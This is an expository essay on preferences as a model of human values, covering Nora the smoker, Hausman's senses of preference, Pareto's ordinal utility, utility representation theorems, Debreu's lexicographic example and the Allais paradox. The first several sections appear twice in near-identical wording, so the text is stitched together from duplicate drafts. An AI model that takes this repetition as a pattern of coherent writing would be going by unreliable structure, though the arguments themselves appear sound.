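# Modelling human values as preferences: orders, utility functions, choices, statements, and where the models fail

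## What a preference is, and how it differs from choice, desire, value and welfare

A preference is a person's comparative evaluation of two options, of the form "X is better than Y, to this person". Economists, decision theorists, philosophers and some AI researchers use preferences to model what people value. They suppose that a person ranks the options, and they turn the ranking into a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. They try to learn the ranking from what the person chooses or says. The idea that a ranking is enough to model what people value dates from around 1900.

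Nora, a smoker, tells her sister on Sunday that she wants to quit, then buys another packet of cigarettes on Monday morning. Her choice is the purchase. In choice theory, the set of options someone chooses from is called a menu, and Nora's menu was a packet or no packet. Her desires conflict, since she craves a cigarette but also wants to climb the stairs to her flat without stopping for breath. Her preference is how she ranks the courses her life might take after weighing everything that matters to her, including the craving, the stairs and the money. Her values are the things she considers worth caring about, such as her health or not being ruled by a habit. Her welfare is how well her life goes, and her doctor may know more about parts of it than she does.

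### Better, to someone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. An evaluation is different from a belief about a matter of fact. Nora's belief that cigarettes damage her lungs affects her preferences, but it is not itself a preference. A subjective evaluation belongs to a person or a group, so a health ministry may be right that quitting is better for everyone even if Nora doesn't rank it above smoking. A comparison needs two items. "I want to quit" mentions only one, so it leaves open what Nora would put up with in order to quit.

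Preferences are described using three relations. Nora weakly prefers X to Y when X is, to her, at least as good as Y. "Weakly" means that a tie is allowed, not that the preference is faint. She strictly prefers X to Y when X is better, meaning that X is at least as good as Y but Y is not at least as good as X. She is indifferent between them when each is at least as good as the other, which makes them equally good. Strict preference therefore holds in only one direction, indifference holds in both, and no pair of options can stand in both relations. Indifference also differs from having no view. If Nora finds two brands equally good, she has compared them, but she may never have compared ten more years of smoking with moving away from all her friends who smoke. These definitions leave open whether a ranking has to be complete (it compares every pair, ties included) and transitive (if X is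 at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z).

It is less obvious what X and Y should be. Economists commonly use bundles of goods, which works well for studying what people buy. But goods matter to people for what they can do with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who must rank a batch of wood against a crate of bricks. Her answer will depend on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or carve a sculpture. Most philosophers therefore take the objects of preference to be states of affairs, which include how the goods are used.

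The states should also exclude one another. Someone who says she prefers having a dog to having a cat might mean that she prefers a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog. If she already has a cat, she might mean that she would like a dog as well. If she already has a dog, she might mean that she would rather not add a cat. Her statement is ambiguous because she could have both a dog and a cat.

"Smoking" and "quitting" have the same defect, since a person can smoke today and quit tomorrow. Suppose we describe Nora's prospects on Monday morning as states of which only one can come about:

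- A: she smokes today and stops for good tomorrow.
- B: she stops for good today.
- C: she smokes today and goes on smoking for years.

Suppose too that she ranks A above B and B above C. Then she was sincere with her sister, because she ranks both states in which she quits soon above the one in which she does not. The purchase fits the same ranking, provided she believes on Monday that she will stop on Tuesday. If that belief is false, she ends up in C, the state she ranks lowest, without ever having preferred it. Nora need not be contradicting herself once the states are spelled out, though she seems to be when we say only that she prefers quitting to smoking and then smokes. This is only one hypothesis. She may in fact rank C above B and have told her sister what her sister wanted to hear, and we cannot determine which is true from the remark and the purchase alone.

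### Preference in one respect and overall

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four things that English speakers mean by "preference". The first is a comparison of enjoyment, as when Hausman says that his mother prefers yellow roses to red ones. The second is favouring. People who speak of racial preferences in hiring do not imply that the employer likes the favoured applicants better or judges them superior. The third is choice, as when a waiter asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad and only wants to know which she chooses. The fourth is comparative evaluation, as when a politician prefers one policy to another, judging it to be better. Hausman thinks that economists mostly use this fourth sense, and that they should.

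People can make such evaluations in one respect or overall. An overall preference takes into account everything the person judges relevant. Hausman's example is Margaret Thatcher, who might have objected to state provision of health care on ideological grounds but seen political reasons to strengthen the National Health Service. To form an overall preference, she would have had to weigh these considerations against each other. Similarly, Nora prefers having the packet when she considers only the next half hour, but prefers not having it when she considers her lungs and her bank account. Hausman notes that forming an overall preference is harder than comparing enjoyments and leaves more room for mistakes.

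Accounts differ on how people get from the one kind of preference to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which each consideration has a weight and the overall preference follows from adding the weights up. On a rival view, people construct their overall preferences when somebody asks, and the framing of the question influences the result. The philosopher Robert Nozick held something close to this view, writing that deciding "not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them". If Nozick was right, Nora may have had no settled ranking to report on Sunday. She may have formed one when she answered her sister and another at the kiosk.

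Hausman also holds that overall preferences determine choices, unless the person blunders in carrying them out, which makes Nora an awkward case. In *Taking Preferences Seriously*, a 2013 review of Hausman's book on preference and welfare, the economist Koen Decancq describes two options for theorists who find that framing or loss aversion has shifted people's choices. They can treat the influence as one more thing that affects preferences, so that preferences and choices still match, or they can treat it as a separate cause of the choice, alongside preference. Hausman chooses the first option. If a craving is treated this way, then on Sunday Nora preferred quitting and on Monday she preferred the packet. On the second option, she preferred quitting throughout, but the craving led her to choose the packet anyway.

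The difference hardly matters for predicting what Nora will buy, but it matters a good deal for working out what she values, because only the second description separates a lapse from a change of mind. To use that description, however, someone has to judge whether she lapsed or changed her mind, and her purchase looks the same in either case.

### Choice, desire, value and welfare

Even someone who never lapses can choose against her preferences, because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Decancq quotes Hausman's example of Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. His actual options are death and eloping with Juliet, and he chooses death. This doesn't show that he preferred death to a life with her, since he did not know that she was alive. Nora's false belief that she will stop on Tuesday likewise leads her to choose against her preferences.

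People can also have preferences about things they cannot choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions preferring to win one lottery prize rather than another, where the buyer can choose the ticket but not the outcome. Nora would rather have lungs that had never been exposed to smoke, but she cannot choose that either.

Desire is closer to preference, and some philosophers define one by the other. In the Encyclopedia of Social Theory's *Preferences* (2006), Christoph Fehige describes preferring one state of affairs to another as desiring it more strongly, or favouring it, and then lists rival accounts of this attitude. Some philosophers think it is a possible cause of action, others merely a disposition to act, and others a disposition to feel, for instance to feel better on hearing that one thing rather than the other has come true. Two further groups think that the concept can't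 be analysed, or that we should give it up. The accounts can disagree about the same person. Nora is disposed to choose the packet, at least near kiosks. But she would be happier to hear that she will have stopped by next summer than that she will not, so on the account based on feeling, she prefers to quit.

Fehige points to a difficulty however closely we tie preference to behaviour. If Nora's preference for the packet is only her tendency to buy it, it cannot explain why she bought it. If the tie is looser, her preference can explain some of what she does, but much of what people do may then fail to match their preferences. I think anyone interested in values should accept this mismatch, because if preferences had to match behaviour, we could not use them to tell when behaviour had gone wrong.

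## What a preference is, and how it differs from choice, desire, value and welfare

A preference is a person's comparative evaluation of two options, of the form "X is better than Y, to this person". Economists, decision theorists, philosophers and some AI researchers use preferences to model what people value. They assume that a person ranks the options, and they turn the ranking into a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. They then try to learn the ranking from what the person chooses or says. The idea that a ranking is enough for this purpose dates from around 1900.

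Nora, a smoker, tells her sister on Sunday that she wants to quit, and on Monday she buys another packet of cigarettes. Her choice is to buy the packet, from a menu (the set of options from which someone chooses) that also included not buying one. Her desires conflict, because she craves a cigarette but also wants to climb the stairs to her flat without stopping for breath. Her preference, all things considered, is how she ranks the courses her life might take once she has weighed the craving, the stairs, the money and whatever else matters to her. Her values are the things she counts as worth caring about, such as her health or her independence from a habit. Her welfare is how well her life goes, and her doctor may know more about parts of that than she does.

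### Better, to someone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. Nora's belief that cigarettes damage her lungs is relevant to her preferences, but it is a belief about a matter of fact, not an evaluation. Preferences are subjective because they belong to a person or a group. A health ministry may be right that quitting is better for everyone, but its statement doesn't describe Nora's ranking. Preferences are comparative because they relate two items. "I want to quit" mentions only one, so it leaves open what Nora would put up with to quit.

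Preferences are described using three relations. Nora weakly prefers X to Y when X is, to her, at least as good as Y. ("Weakly" allows for a tie and does not mean "faintly".) She strictly prefers X to Y when X is better to her, meaning that X is at least as good as Y but Y is not at least as good as X. She is indifferent between them when they are equally good to her, meaning that each is at least as good as the other. It follows that if she strictly prefers X to Y, she cannot also strictly prefer Y to X or be indifferent between them. If she is indifferent between X and Y, she is also indifferent between Y and X.

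Indifference also differs from having no view. If Nora finds two brands equally good, she has compared them, but she may never have compared ten more years of smoking with moving away from all her friends who smoke. These definitions leave open whether a ranking has to be complete (it compares every pair, ties included) and transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z).

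It is less obvious what X and Y should be. Economists commonly use bundles of goods, which suits the study of shopping, but goods matter to people for what they can do with them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how someone ranks a batch of wood against a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Most philosophers therefore take the objects of preference to be states of affairs, whose descriptions can include how the goods are used.

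The states being compared should also be mutually exclusive. Someone who says that she prefers having a dog to having a cat might mean that she would rather have a dog and no cat than a cat and no dog. If she already has a cat, she might mean that she would like a dog as well, and if she already has a dog, that she would rather not add a cat. The sentence is ambiguous because she could have both.

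"Smoking" and "quitting" have the same defect, since a person can smoke today and quit tomorrow. Suppose instead that Nora's prospects on Monday morning are these, of which only one can come about:

- A: she smokes today and stops for good tomorrow.
- B: she stops for good today.
- C: she smokes today and goes on smoking for years.

Suppose too that she ranks A above B and B above C. Then she was sincere with her sister, because she ranks both states in which she quits above the one in which she goes on smoking. The purchase fits the same ranking, provided she believes on Monday that she will stop on Tuesday. If that belief is false, she ends up in C, the lowest-ranked state, without ever having preferred it. Nora seems to contradict herself if we say only that she prefers quitting to smoking and then smokes, but her behaviour can be consistent once the states are spelled out. This is only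 one hypothesis. She may in fact rank C above B and have told her sister what her sister wanted to hear, and the remark and the purchase are not enough to settle which is true.

### Preference in one respect and overall

In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) distinguishes four everyday meanings of "preference". The first is a comparison of enjoyment, as when Hausman says that his mother prefers yellow roses to red ones. The second is favouring, as in racial preferences in hiring, which do not imply that the employer likes the favoured applicants better or judges them superior. The third is choice, as when a waiter asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad and only wants to know which she chooses. The fourth is comparative evaluation, as when a politician prefers one policy to another, meaning that she judges it to be better.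 Hausman thinks that economists mostly use this last sense, and that they should.

People can make such evaluations in one respect or overall. In Hausman's example, Margaret Thatcher might have objected to state provision of health care on ideological grounds but seen political reasons to strengthen the National Health Service. To form an overall preference, she would have had to weigh these considerations against each other. Nora faces a similar conflict, because she prefers having the packet when she considers the next half hour but prefers not having it when she considers her lungs and her bank account. Her overall preference takes in every consideration she judges relevant. Hausman notes that forming an overall preference is harder than comparing enjoyments and leaves more room for mistakes.

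Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people get from preferences in single respects to an overall preference. On one view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each consideration has a weight, and adding up the weights gives the overall preference. On a rival view, people construct their overall preferences when asked, and the framing of the question influences the result. The philosopher Robert Nozick held a view close to this, writing that deciding "not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them". If Nozick was right, Nora may have had no settled ranking to report on Sunday. She may have formed one when she answered her sister and another at the kiosk.

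Hausman also holds that overall preferences determine choices, unless the person makes a mistake in carrying them out, which makes Nora an awkward case. *Taking Preferences Seriously*, the economist Koen Decancq's 2013 review of Hausman's book on preference and welfare, describes two ways theorists can respond when they find that framing or loss aversion has shifted people's choices. They can treat the influence as another factor affecting preferences, so that preference and choice still match, or as a separate cause of the choice, alongside preference. Hausman takes the first approach. If it is applied to a craving, Nora preferred quitting on Sunday and the packet on Monday. On the second approach, she preferred quitting on both days, but the craving led her to choose the packet.

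The difference between preference and choice may hardly matter for predicting what Nora will buy, but it matters a good deal for working out what she values. A theorist who allows the two to differ can distinguish a lapse from a change of mind. But the theorist then has to decide which of these took place, and the purchase looks the same in both cases.

### Choice, desire, value and welfare

Even someone who never lapses can choose against her preferences, because choices also depend on beliefs. Decancq quotes Hausman's example of Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. His actual options are to die or to elope with Juliet, and he chooses death. This doesn't show that he preferred death to a life with her, because he did not know that she was alive. Nora's false belief that she will stop on Tuesday likewise leads her to choose against her preferences.

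People also have preferences about things they cannot choose. They prefer winning one lottery prize to winning another, although they can choose only whether to buy a ticket. Nora would rather have lungs that had never been exposed to smoke, but she cannot choose to have them.

Desire is closer to preference, and some philosophers define one in terms of the other. Christoph Fehige's *Preferences*, in the Encyclopedia of Social Theory (2006), describes preferring one state of affairs to another as desiring it more strongly, or favouring it, and then lists rival accounts of what sort of attitude this is. Some philosophers take it to be a possible cause of action, others a mere disposition to act, and others a disposition to feel, for instance to feel better on hearing that one thing has come true rather than the other. Still others think that the concept resists analysis, or that everyone should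 give it up. These accounts can imply different preferences for the same person. Nora is disposed to buy the packet, at least near kiosks, so she prefers it if preference is a disposition to act. But she would be happier to hear that she will have stopped by next summer than that she will not, so on the account in terms of feeling she prefers to quit.

Fehige sees a problem with both ways of relating preference to behaviour. If Nora's preference for the packet is just her tendency to buy it, it cannot explain why she bought it. If it is less closely tied to behaviour, much of what people do may not match their preferences. Anyone interested in values has good reason to accept this mismatch, because if preferences always matched behaviour, we could not use them to tell when behaviour had gone wrong.

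Values differ from preferences in form. Nora may value both her health and an evening outside the pub with friends who smoke, but only an overall preference settles whether that evening is worth a slightly worse cough. Preferences also include more than values do. Decancq counts passions and whims among the things that shape them, along with moral and aesthetic considerations. Nora may prefer the blue packet to the red one without thinking that blueness is worth anything. A ranking of all her preferences will include that whim along with her concern for her health, and the order alone does not show which is the whim.

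Decancq reports Hausman's point that very few people confuse "What do I prefer?" with "What is best for me?". If Nora wants her sister to stop smoking too, and the sister does so years later in another country without telling her, Nora's preference is satisfied, but it is hard to see what she has gained. Theories of welfare differ on how much this matters. Some identify welfare with material conditions, some with mental states such as happiness, and some with the satisfaction of the person's wishes. Preference is part of what welfare is only in the last group.

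### From pleasure to rankings

For most of the nineteenth century, utility meant something people feel. Jeremy Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, defined it as the property of an object by which it tends to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. William Stanley Jevons, in *The theory of political economy*, first published in 1871, described the problem of economics as how "to maximise pleasure". On this view, Nora prefers the packet because it promises her more pleasure, and her preference follows from the quantities of pleasure. But no one could measure these quantities, and as Muramatsu recounts in *The death and resurrection of 'economics with psychology'*, Jevons and his contemporaries estimated them from the money people spend. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto found a way to do without the measurements, which his biographer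 Mornati (2020), in *Vilfredo Pareto*, traces to a talk Pareto prepared in December 1898. Pareto argued that a person who passes from one combination of goods to another knows whether her utility has risen or fallen, even if nobody can say by how much, so any function that rises and falls with it can replace it. By 1900 he no longer started from pleasure. He imagined a volume in which each page lists combinations that are equally good to some person, with the pages in order of preference. The page numbers are then all the utility the theory needs, and any other numbering that keeps the order works as well. Economists call this ordinal utility, meaning utility that represents only the ranking.

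Pareto's ranking could still be something in a person's mind, and so could the one that John Hicks and Roy Allen used in 1934 when they argued for excluding measured utility from economics. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938, proposing to define preference by choice and so to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". On that definition, Nora prefers the packet because she took it at the kiosk when she could have gone without, and there is no inner ranking behind the purchase. The proposal was influential, but economists have largely declined to follow it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and most now seem to treat preferences as mental rankings again. Samuelson himself may not have held to it for long. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) reviews his work as a doctoral student at Harvard and concludes that he favoured ordinal utility from about the middle of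 1938, and that the familiar picture of him as determined to rid economics of utility is misleading.

### Three claims

Pareto wanted to explain exchange and prices, and for that a ranking of bundles was enough. Using rankings to model what people value asks more of them. It rests on three claims:

1. A preference ranking can represent what a person values.
2. An observer can learn that ranking from what the person chooses or says.
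3. Satisfying the ranking serves the person.

One of these claims can be false while another is true. Nora might have a definite ranking that nobody can recover, because what she says conflicts with what she buys. Or an observer might establish beyond doubt that she ranks a lifetime of smoking above quitting, but a friend who kept her supplied with cigarettes might still be harming her.

The claim about serving the person also has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, being well off consists in getting what one prefers. Few philosophers say this of every preference, but some defend restricted versions, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues for one that counts only informed preferences. Hausman rejects the strong form but accepts a weaker one, in which people's preferences are evidence of what is good for them when they are well informed and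 looking to their own interests. In his view, such people prefer things because those things are good for them, not the other way round.

Learning preferences from choices is also in tension with using them as a guide to welfare. People choose out of concern for other people, justice and their commitments as well as for themselves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no single notion of preference seems able to keep a strong link to both choice and welfare. Suppose Nora bought the packet for a colleague who had just had bad news. A ranking that accounts for the purchase has to include her concern for the colleague, but a ranking meant to measure how well her own life is going may have to leave it out.

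## Orders and the utility functions that represent them

Pareto could number the pages of his imaginary volume because he assumed they came in order. Whether we can number a person's preferences in the same way depends on a few properties of the relation "at least as good as".

### Preorders, weak orders and total orders

Nora's canteen serves curry, lasagne, an omelette and soup. Her relation "at least as good as" over these meals may be complete, meaning that she can compare any two of them. It may also be transitive, meaning that if curry is at least as good as lasagne, and lasagne is at least as good as soup, then curry is at least as good as soup. It may have two further properties.

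- It is reflexive if every meal is at least as good as itself.
- It is antisymmetric if two different meals are never each at least as good as the other, so that there are no ties.

A complete relation is also reflexive, because completeness applies to every pair of meals, including each meal paired with itself. Different combinations of the properties give different kinds of order, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several alternative names for them.

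| Order | Properties | Example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preorder | reflexive, transitive | curry best, soup worst, lasagne and omelette never compared | quasi-order |
| Weak order | complete, transitive | curry best, lasagne and omelette equally good, soup worst | total preorder, complete quasi-ordering |
| Total order | complete, transitive, antisymmetric | curry, then lasagne, then omelette, then soup | linear ordering, chain, complete ordering |

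A weak order is a preorder that compares every pair of options, and a total order is a weak order without ties.

Authors use "weak order" in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) applies the term to "at least as good as" when that relation is complete and transitive. *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds* (Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet, 2006) applies it to "better than" when that relation is asymmetric (if X is better than Y, then Y is not better than X) and negatively transitive (if X is not better than Y, and Y is not better than Z, then X is not better than Z).

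The two usages agree as long as the person has compared everything. If Nora has never compared lasagne with the omelette, her relation "at least as good as" is incomplete, so it is not a weak order in the encyclopedia's sense. But she still ranks curry above both meals and both above soup, as she would if she found them equally good. Her relation "better than" is therefore a weak order in the sense of Aleskerov and colleagues, and someone who knows only that relation can't tell whether she finds the two meals equally good or hasn't compared them.

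### Numbers for a finite set

A utility function u represents Nora's ranking if u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when she ranks X at least as high as Y. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive.

One half of this theorem follows from the properties of numbers. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so any ranking that matches the numbers must have both properties. For the other half, we can find the numbers by counting. Let u(X) be the number of options that X is at least as good as, including X itself. If Nora's ranking is the weak order in the table, curry gets 4, lasagne and the omelette get 3 each, and soup gets 1.

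To see that counting always works, first suppose X is at least as good as Y. By transitivity, X is also at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as. So everything counted for Y is also counted for X, and u(X) ≥ u(Y).

If X is not at least as good as Y, then by completeness Y is at least as good as X. By transitivity, Y's count includes everything in X's count. It also includes Y itself, which X's count leaves out, so u(Y) is greater than u(X). The two cases show that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X is at least as good as Y.

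Without completeness, the second case fails. In the preorder, where Nora has never compared lasagne with the omelette, curry gets 4, lasagne and the omelette get 2 each, and soup gets 1. The equal scores wrongly suggest that lasagne and the omelette are tied. No other numbers would work, because equal scores represent a tie and unequal scores represent a preference, and she has neither for a pair she has not compared.

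Without transitivity, both cases can fail. Suppose Nora preferred curry to lasagne, lasagne to the omelette and the omelette to curry, with soup below them all. Each of the three better meals would then get a count of 3 (itself, the meal it beats, and soup), although she is not indifferent between any of them. Psychologists and philosophers question whether real preferences are complete or transitive, but the theorem applies only to preferences that are both.

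### Infinitely many options

Counting the options worse than each one can fail when there are infinitely many options. If someone ranks bank balances in whole pounds, including debts, and always prefers more money, every balance is better than infinitely many others, so every count is infinite.

Aleskerov and colleagues avoid this problem by using weights. Their method works for any countable set, meaning one whose members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. The first option on the list gets a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. Then u(X), which never exceeds 1, is the total weight of the options that X is at least as good as. (They add up the weights of the options that X is strictly better than, which gives different numbers but the same order.)

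If the list of balances is 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, …, a balance of zero has a total weight of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. The total for a balance of one pound also includes the second item's weight, so it is 2/3 + 1/4 = 11/12. The total for a debt of one pound excludes the first item's weight, so it is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The earlier proof then works with "total weight" in place of "count". *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture notes by Dean, proves the same result by taking the options one at a time and fitting a number for each among those already in use. There is always room because there is another real number between any two different ones.

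Some sets are uncountable, meaning that their members cannot be put into a list. The real numbers are the standard example. Bundles of goods are another if their quantities can vary continuously, so economists cannot ignore such sets. Preferences over an uncountable set can still have a utility function. If someone prefers more water to less, the number of litres is one. Whether a utility function exists depends on a condition associated with the economist Gérard Debreu. There must be a countable selection of options such that, whenever X is better than Y, some Z in the selection has X at least as good as Z and Z at least as good as Y. For water, the selection can be the amounts that are rational numbers of litres. Z may be X or Y itself. If Z had to lie strictly between them, the condition would exclude the whole numbers, which have a utility function even though no whole number lies between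 3 and 4.

A complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if and only if it meets this condition. Roughly, the condition is necessary because the fractions are countable and one of them lies between any two different real numbers, so any ranking that fits into the real numbers must have a similar countable selection. It is sufficient because the weights give each selected option a number, and every other option can then take the smallest number that is at least as large as the numbers of all selected options no better than it. Jumps in the ranking need some extra care.

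Lexicographic preferences fail the condition. Imagine a diner who scores meals for health and for taste, where any real number is a possible score. She always prefers the healthier meal, and lets taste decide only when two meals are equally healthy, much as a dictionary looks at the second letter only when the first letters match. Her ranking of pairs of scores is complete, transitive and free of ties. Yet no real-valued function represents it, as Debreu showed in 1954. The argument supposes that there is such a function and derives a contradiction:

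1. For any health score h, the meal with health h and taste 1 is better than the meal with health h and taste 0. So u(h, 1) > u(h, 0), and there is an interval between these two numbers.
2. If k is a higher health score than h, even the meal with health k and taste 0 is better than the meal with health h and taste 1. So the interval for k lies entirely above the interval for h, and no two intervals overlap.
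3. Every interval contains a fraction. Each real number h would therefore have a fraction of its own.
4. But the fractions fit into a list and the real numbers do not, so there are not enough fractions to go round.

The diner's ranking is consistent and lets her choose between any two meals. But no real-valued utility function can represent it, because each health score would need its own interval of utilities, and the real line can't hold that many intervals without overlap. The problem depends on scoring health with unlimited precision. If health came in whole points and taste ran from 0 to 1, health plus half of taste would represent her ranking.

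Economists usually avoid such cases by assuming that preferences are continuous. This means that if X stays at least as good as Y while both change gradually towards some limit, X is still at least as good as Y at the limit. The diner's preferences are not continuous. The diner prefers a meal with health 1/n and taste 0 to a meal with health 0 and taste 1, however large n is, but at the limit the first meal's health score is 0 and the diner prefers the second. Dean proves a simple version of Debreu's theorem that complete, transitive and continuous preferences always have a utility function, provided the set of bundles contains every mixture of any two of its members. The continuity assumption is convenient, but it excludes anyone who would not give up even a small amount of health for any amount of pleasure.

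### Why the differences mean nothing yet

Scores of 4, 3, 3 and 1 represent Nora's ranking, but scores of 100, 2, 2 and 1 represent it just as well, as does any strictly increasing function of the original scores. Compared with lasagne's lead over soup, curry's lead over lasagne is half as large in the first set and 98 times as large in the second. Her ranking gives no reason to favour either set, so the sizes of the gaps carry no information about her.

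Averages of ordinal utilities are equally meaningless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one prospect offers equal chances of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers equal chances of utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if 5 is the highest utility of all, we can replace it with 10 without changing the order of the outcomes, and then the second prospect has the higher average, 5 against 3. Someone who has to choose without knowing which outcome she will get therefore cannot use an ordinal utility function to decide.

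### Gambles and cardinal utility

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern obtained more informative numbers in the 1940s by asking how a person ranks gambles as well as outcomes, an idea that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had put forward in 1926. A gamble gives each of several outcomes with a known probability. A certain outcome counts as a gamble with probability 1, and the prizes in a gamble may themselves be gambles. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the first two axioms are completeness and transitivity, now applied to gambles. The other two are these, for any gambles L, M and N:

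- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M if and only if a chance p of L, and otherwise N, is at least as good as the same chance p of M, and otherwise N.

In the last axiom, p must be greater than zero. If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function for the outcomes such that she always ranks gambles by their expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The converse also holds. According to *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019), von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 appendix setting out their axioms did not include independence as a separate condition, and later authors made it explicit.

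Independence has attracted most of the criticism, but continuity is also a stronger assumption than it looks. It implies that some gamble between dying and gaining $10 is exactly as good as staying as you are. Many people reject any such gamble when they hear it described. But the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and crossing a road carries a small risk of death. Someone who put survival before money the way the diner puts health before taste would have to leave the note.

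To construct the utilities, we assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome B in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Suppose Nora likes curry best and soup least, and is indifferent between lasagne for certain and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of curry and a 0.3 chance of soup. Then u(lasagne) = 0.7, because the expected utility of the gamble is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0. If she were indifferent at a 0.1 chance of curry instead, u(lasagne) would be 0.1, only slightly above the utility of soup.

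These numbers also work for more complicated gambles. Suppose the canteen offers a surprise meal, with a 0.5 chance of lasagne, a 0.3 chance of curry and a 0.2 chance of soup. By independence, Nora can replace the lasagne with the curry-or-soup gamble she finds equally good, without making the surprise meal better or worse. Her total chance of curry is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, which is the expected utility of the surprise meal. Since this is less than lasagne's utility of 0.7, she prefers lasagne for certain. Every gamble over the four meals can be reduced in this way to a gamble between curry and soup, and she prefers gambles with a larger chance of curry.

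The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Giving soup 10 and curry 60 would have put lasagne at 45, still seven tenths of the way from soup to curry. In general, two utility functions of this kind represent the same preferences over gambles if and only if one is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The zero point and the unit are therefore conventions, but ratios of differences stay the same. Curry's lead over lasagne is three sevenths of lasagne's lead over soup on both the 0-to-1 and 10-to-60 scales. Utility is called cardinal when these ratios are meaningful. Ratios of the utilities themselves are not meaningful, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

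### The Allais choices

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that threatens the whole construction. The amounts vary from one author to another. In the version that the philosopher Lara Buchak uses in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the prizes are $1 million and $5 million, and the probabilities are those of drawing one ticket out of 100:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
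|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Q1 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| P2 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Q2 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer P1 to Q1 but Q2 to P2. P1 makes them rich for certain, and they would hate to draw ticket 1 after turning down P1. With either P2 or Q2 they will probably get nothing, and a 10% chance hardly differs from an 11% chance, so they choose the bigger prize.

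No utility function allows both preferences. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If P1 has a higher expected utility than Q1, then

u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

If Q2 has a higher expected utility than P2, then

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

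and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

The two results contradict each other. The derivation holds whatever the money is worth to the person, so the contradiction remains even if a fifth million is worth less to her than the first.

The last column of the table shows the conflict with independence. On tickets 12 to 100, P1 and Q1 give the same prize, and so do P2 and Q2. On the other eleven tickets, both choices are between $1 million for certain and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. Independence therefore implies that someone who prefers P1 to Q1 must also prefer P2 to Q2. Mongin notes that this argument also assumes that people treat a gamble over gambles as equivalent to a simple gamble with the same overall probabilities. People's choices in experiments could violate that assumption rather than independence, although most decision theorists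 have blamed independence.

Experiments better support the claim that many people have the Allais preferences than Buchak's claim that most do. Mongin reports that in five studies published between 1968 and 1979, between 27% and 61% of people made choices that violated expected utility, and 61% was something of an outlier. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) examined data from 81 experiments and called the pattern "fragile". It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and tends to reverse in some other designs.

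Mongin argues that Allais was objecting to the axiom as a standard of rationality, not just as a prediction. For judging such a standard, what people choose after thinking it over matters more than how common the pattern is. A few small experiments have tested this. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky let people choose, gave them written arguments for each side, and let them choose again. Some still violated expected utility the second time. Kenneth MacCrimmon's earlier study, which followed up businessmen's choices with interviews, suggested that people tend to correct such violations on reflection. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson compared the choices of 19 people with the general rules those people endorsed, and concluded that many careful people violate some of the axioms "even upon reflection". So the Allais preferences do not always seem to be a slip that people are glad to correct, though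 they may still be irrational, since people can persist in a mistake.

### Is independence a requirement of rationality?

Defenders of the axiom point out that only one ticket will be drawn. Wine can improve a meal because the diner has both at once, but nobody gets the prizes on both ticket 1 and ticket 50. If the ticket drawn is one of the last 89, the person gets the same prize whether she chose P1 or Q1. If it is one of the first eleven, she gets none of the prizes on the last 89. Defenders conclude that the prizes on the last 89 tickets should not affect her choice.

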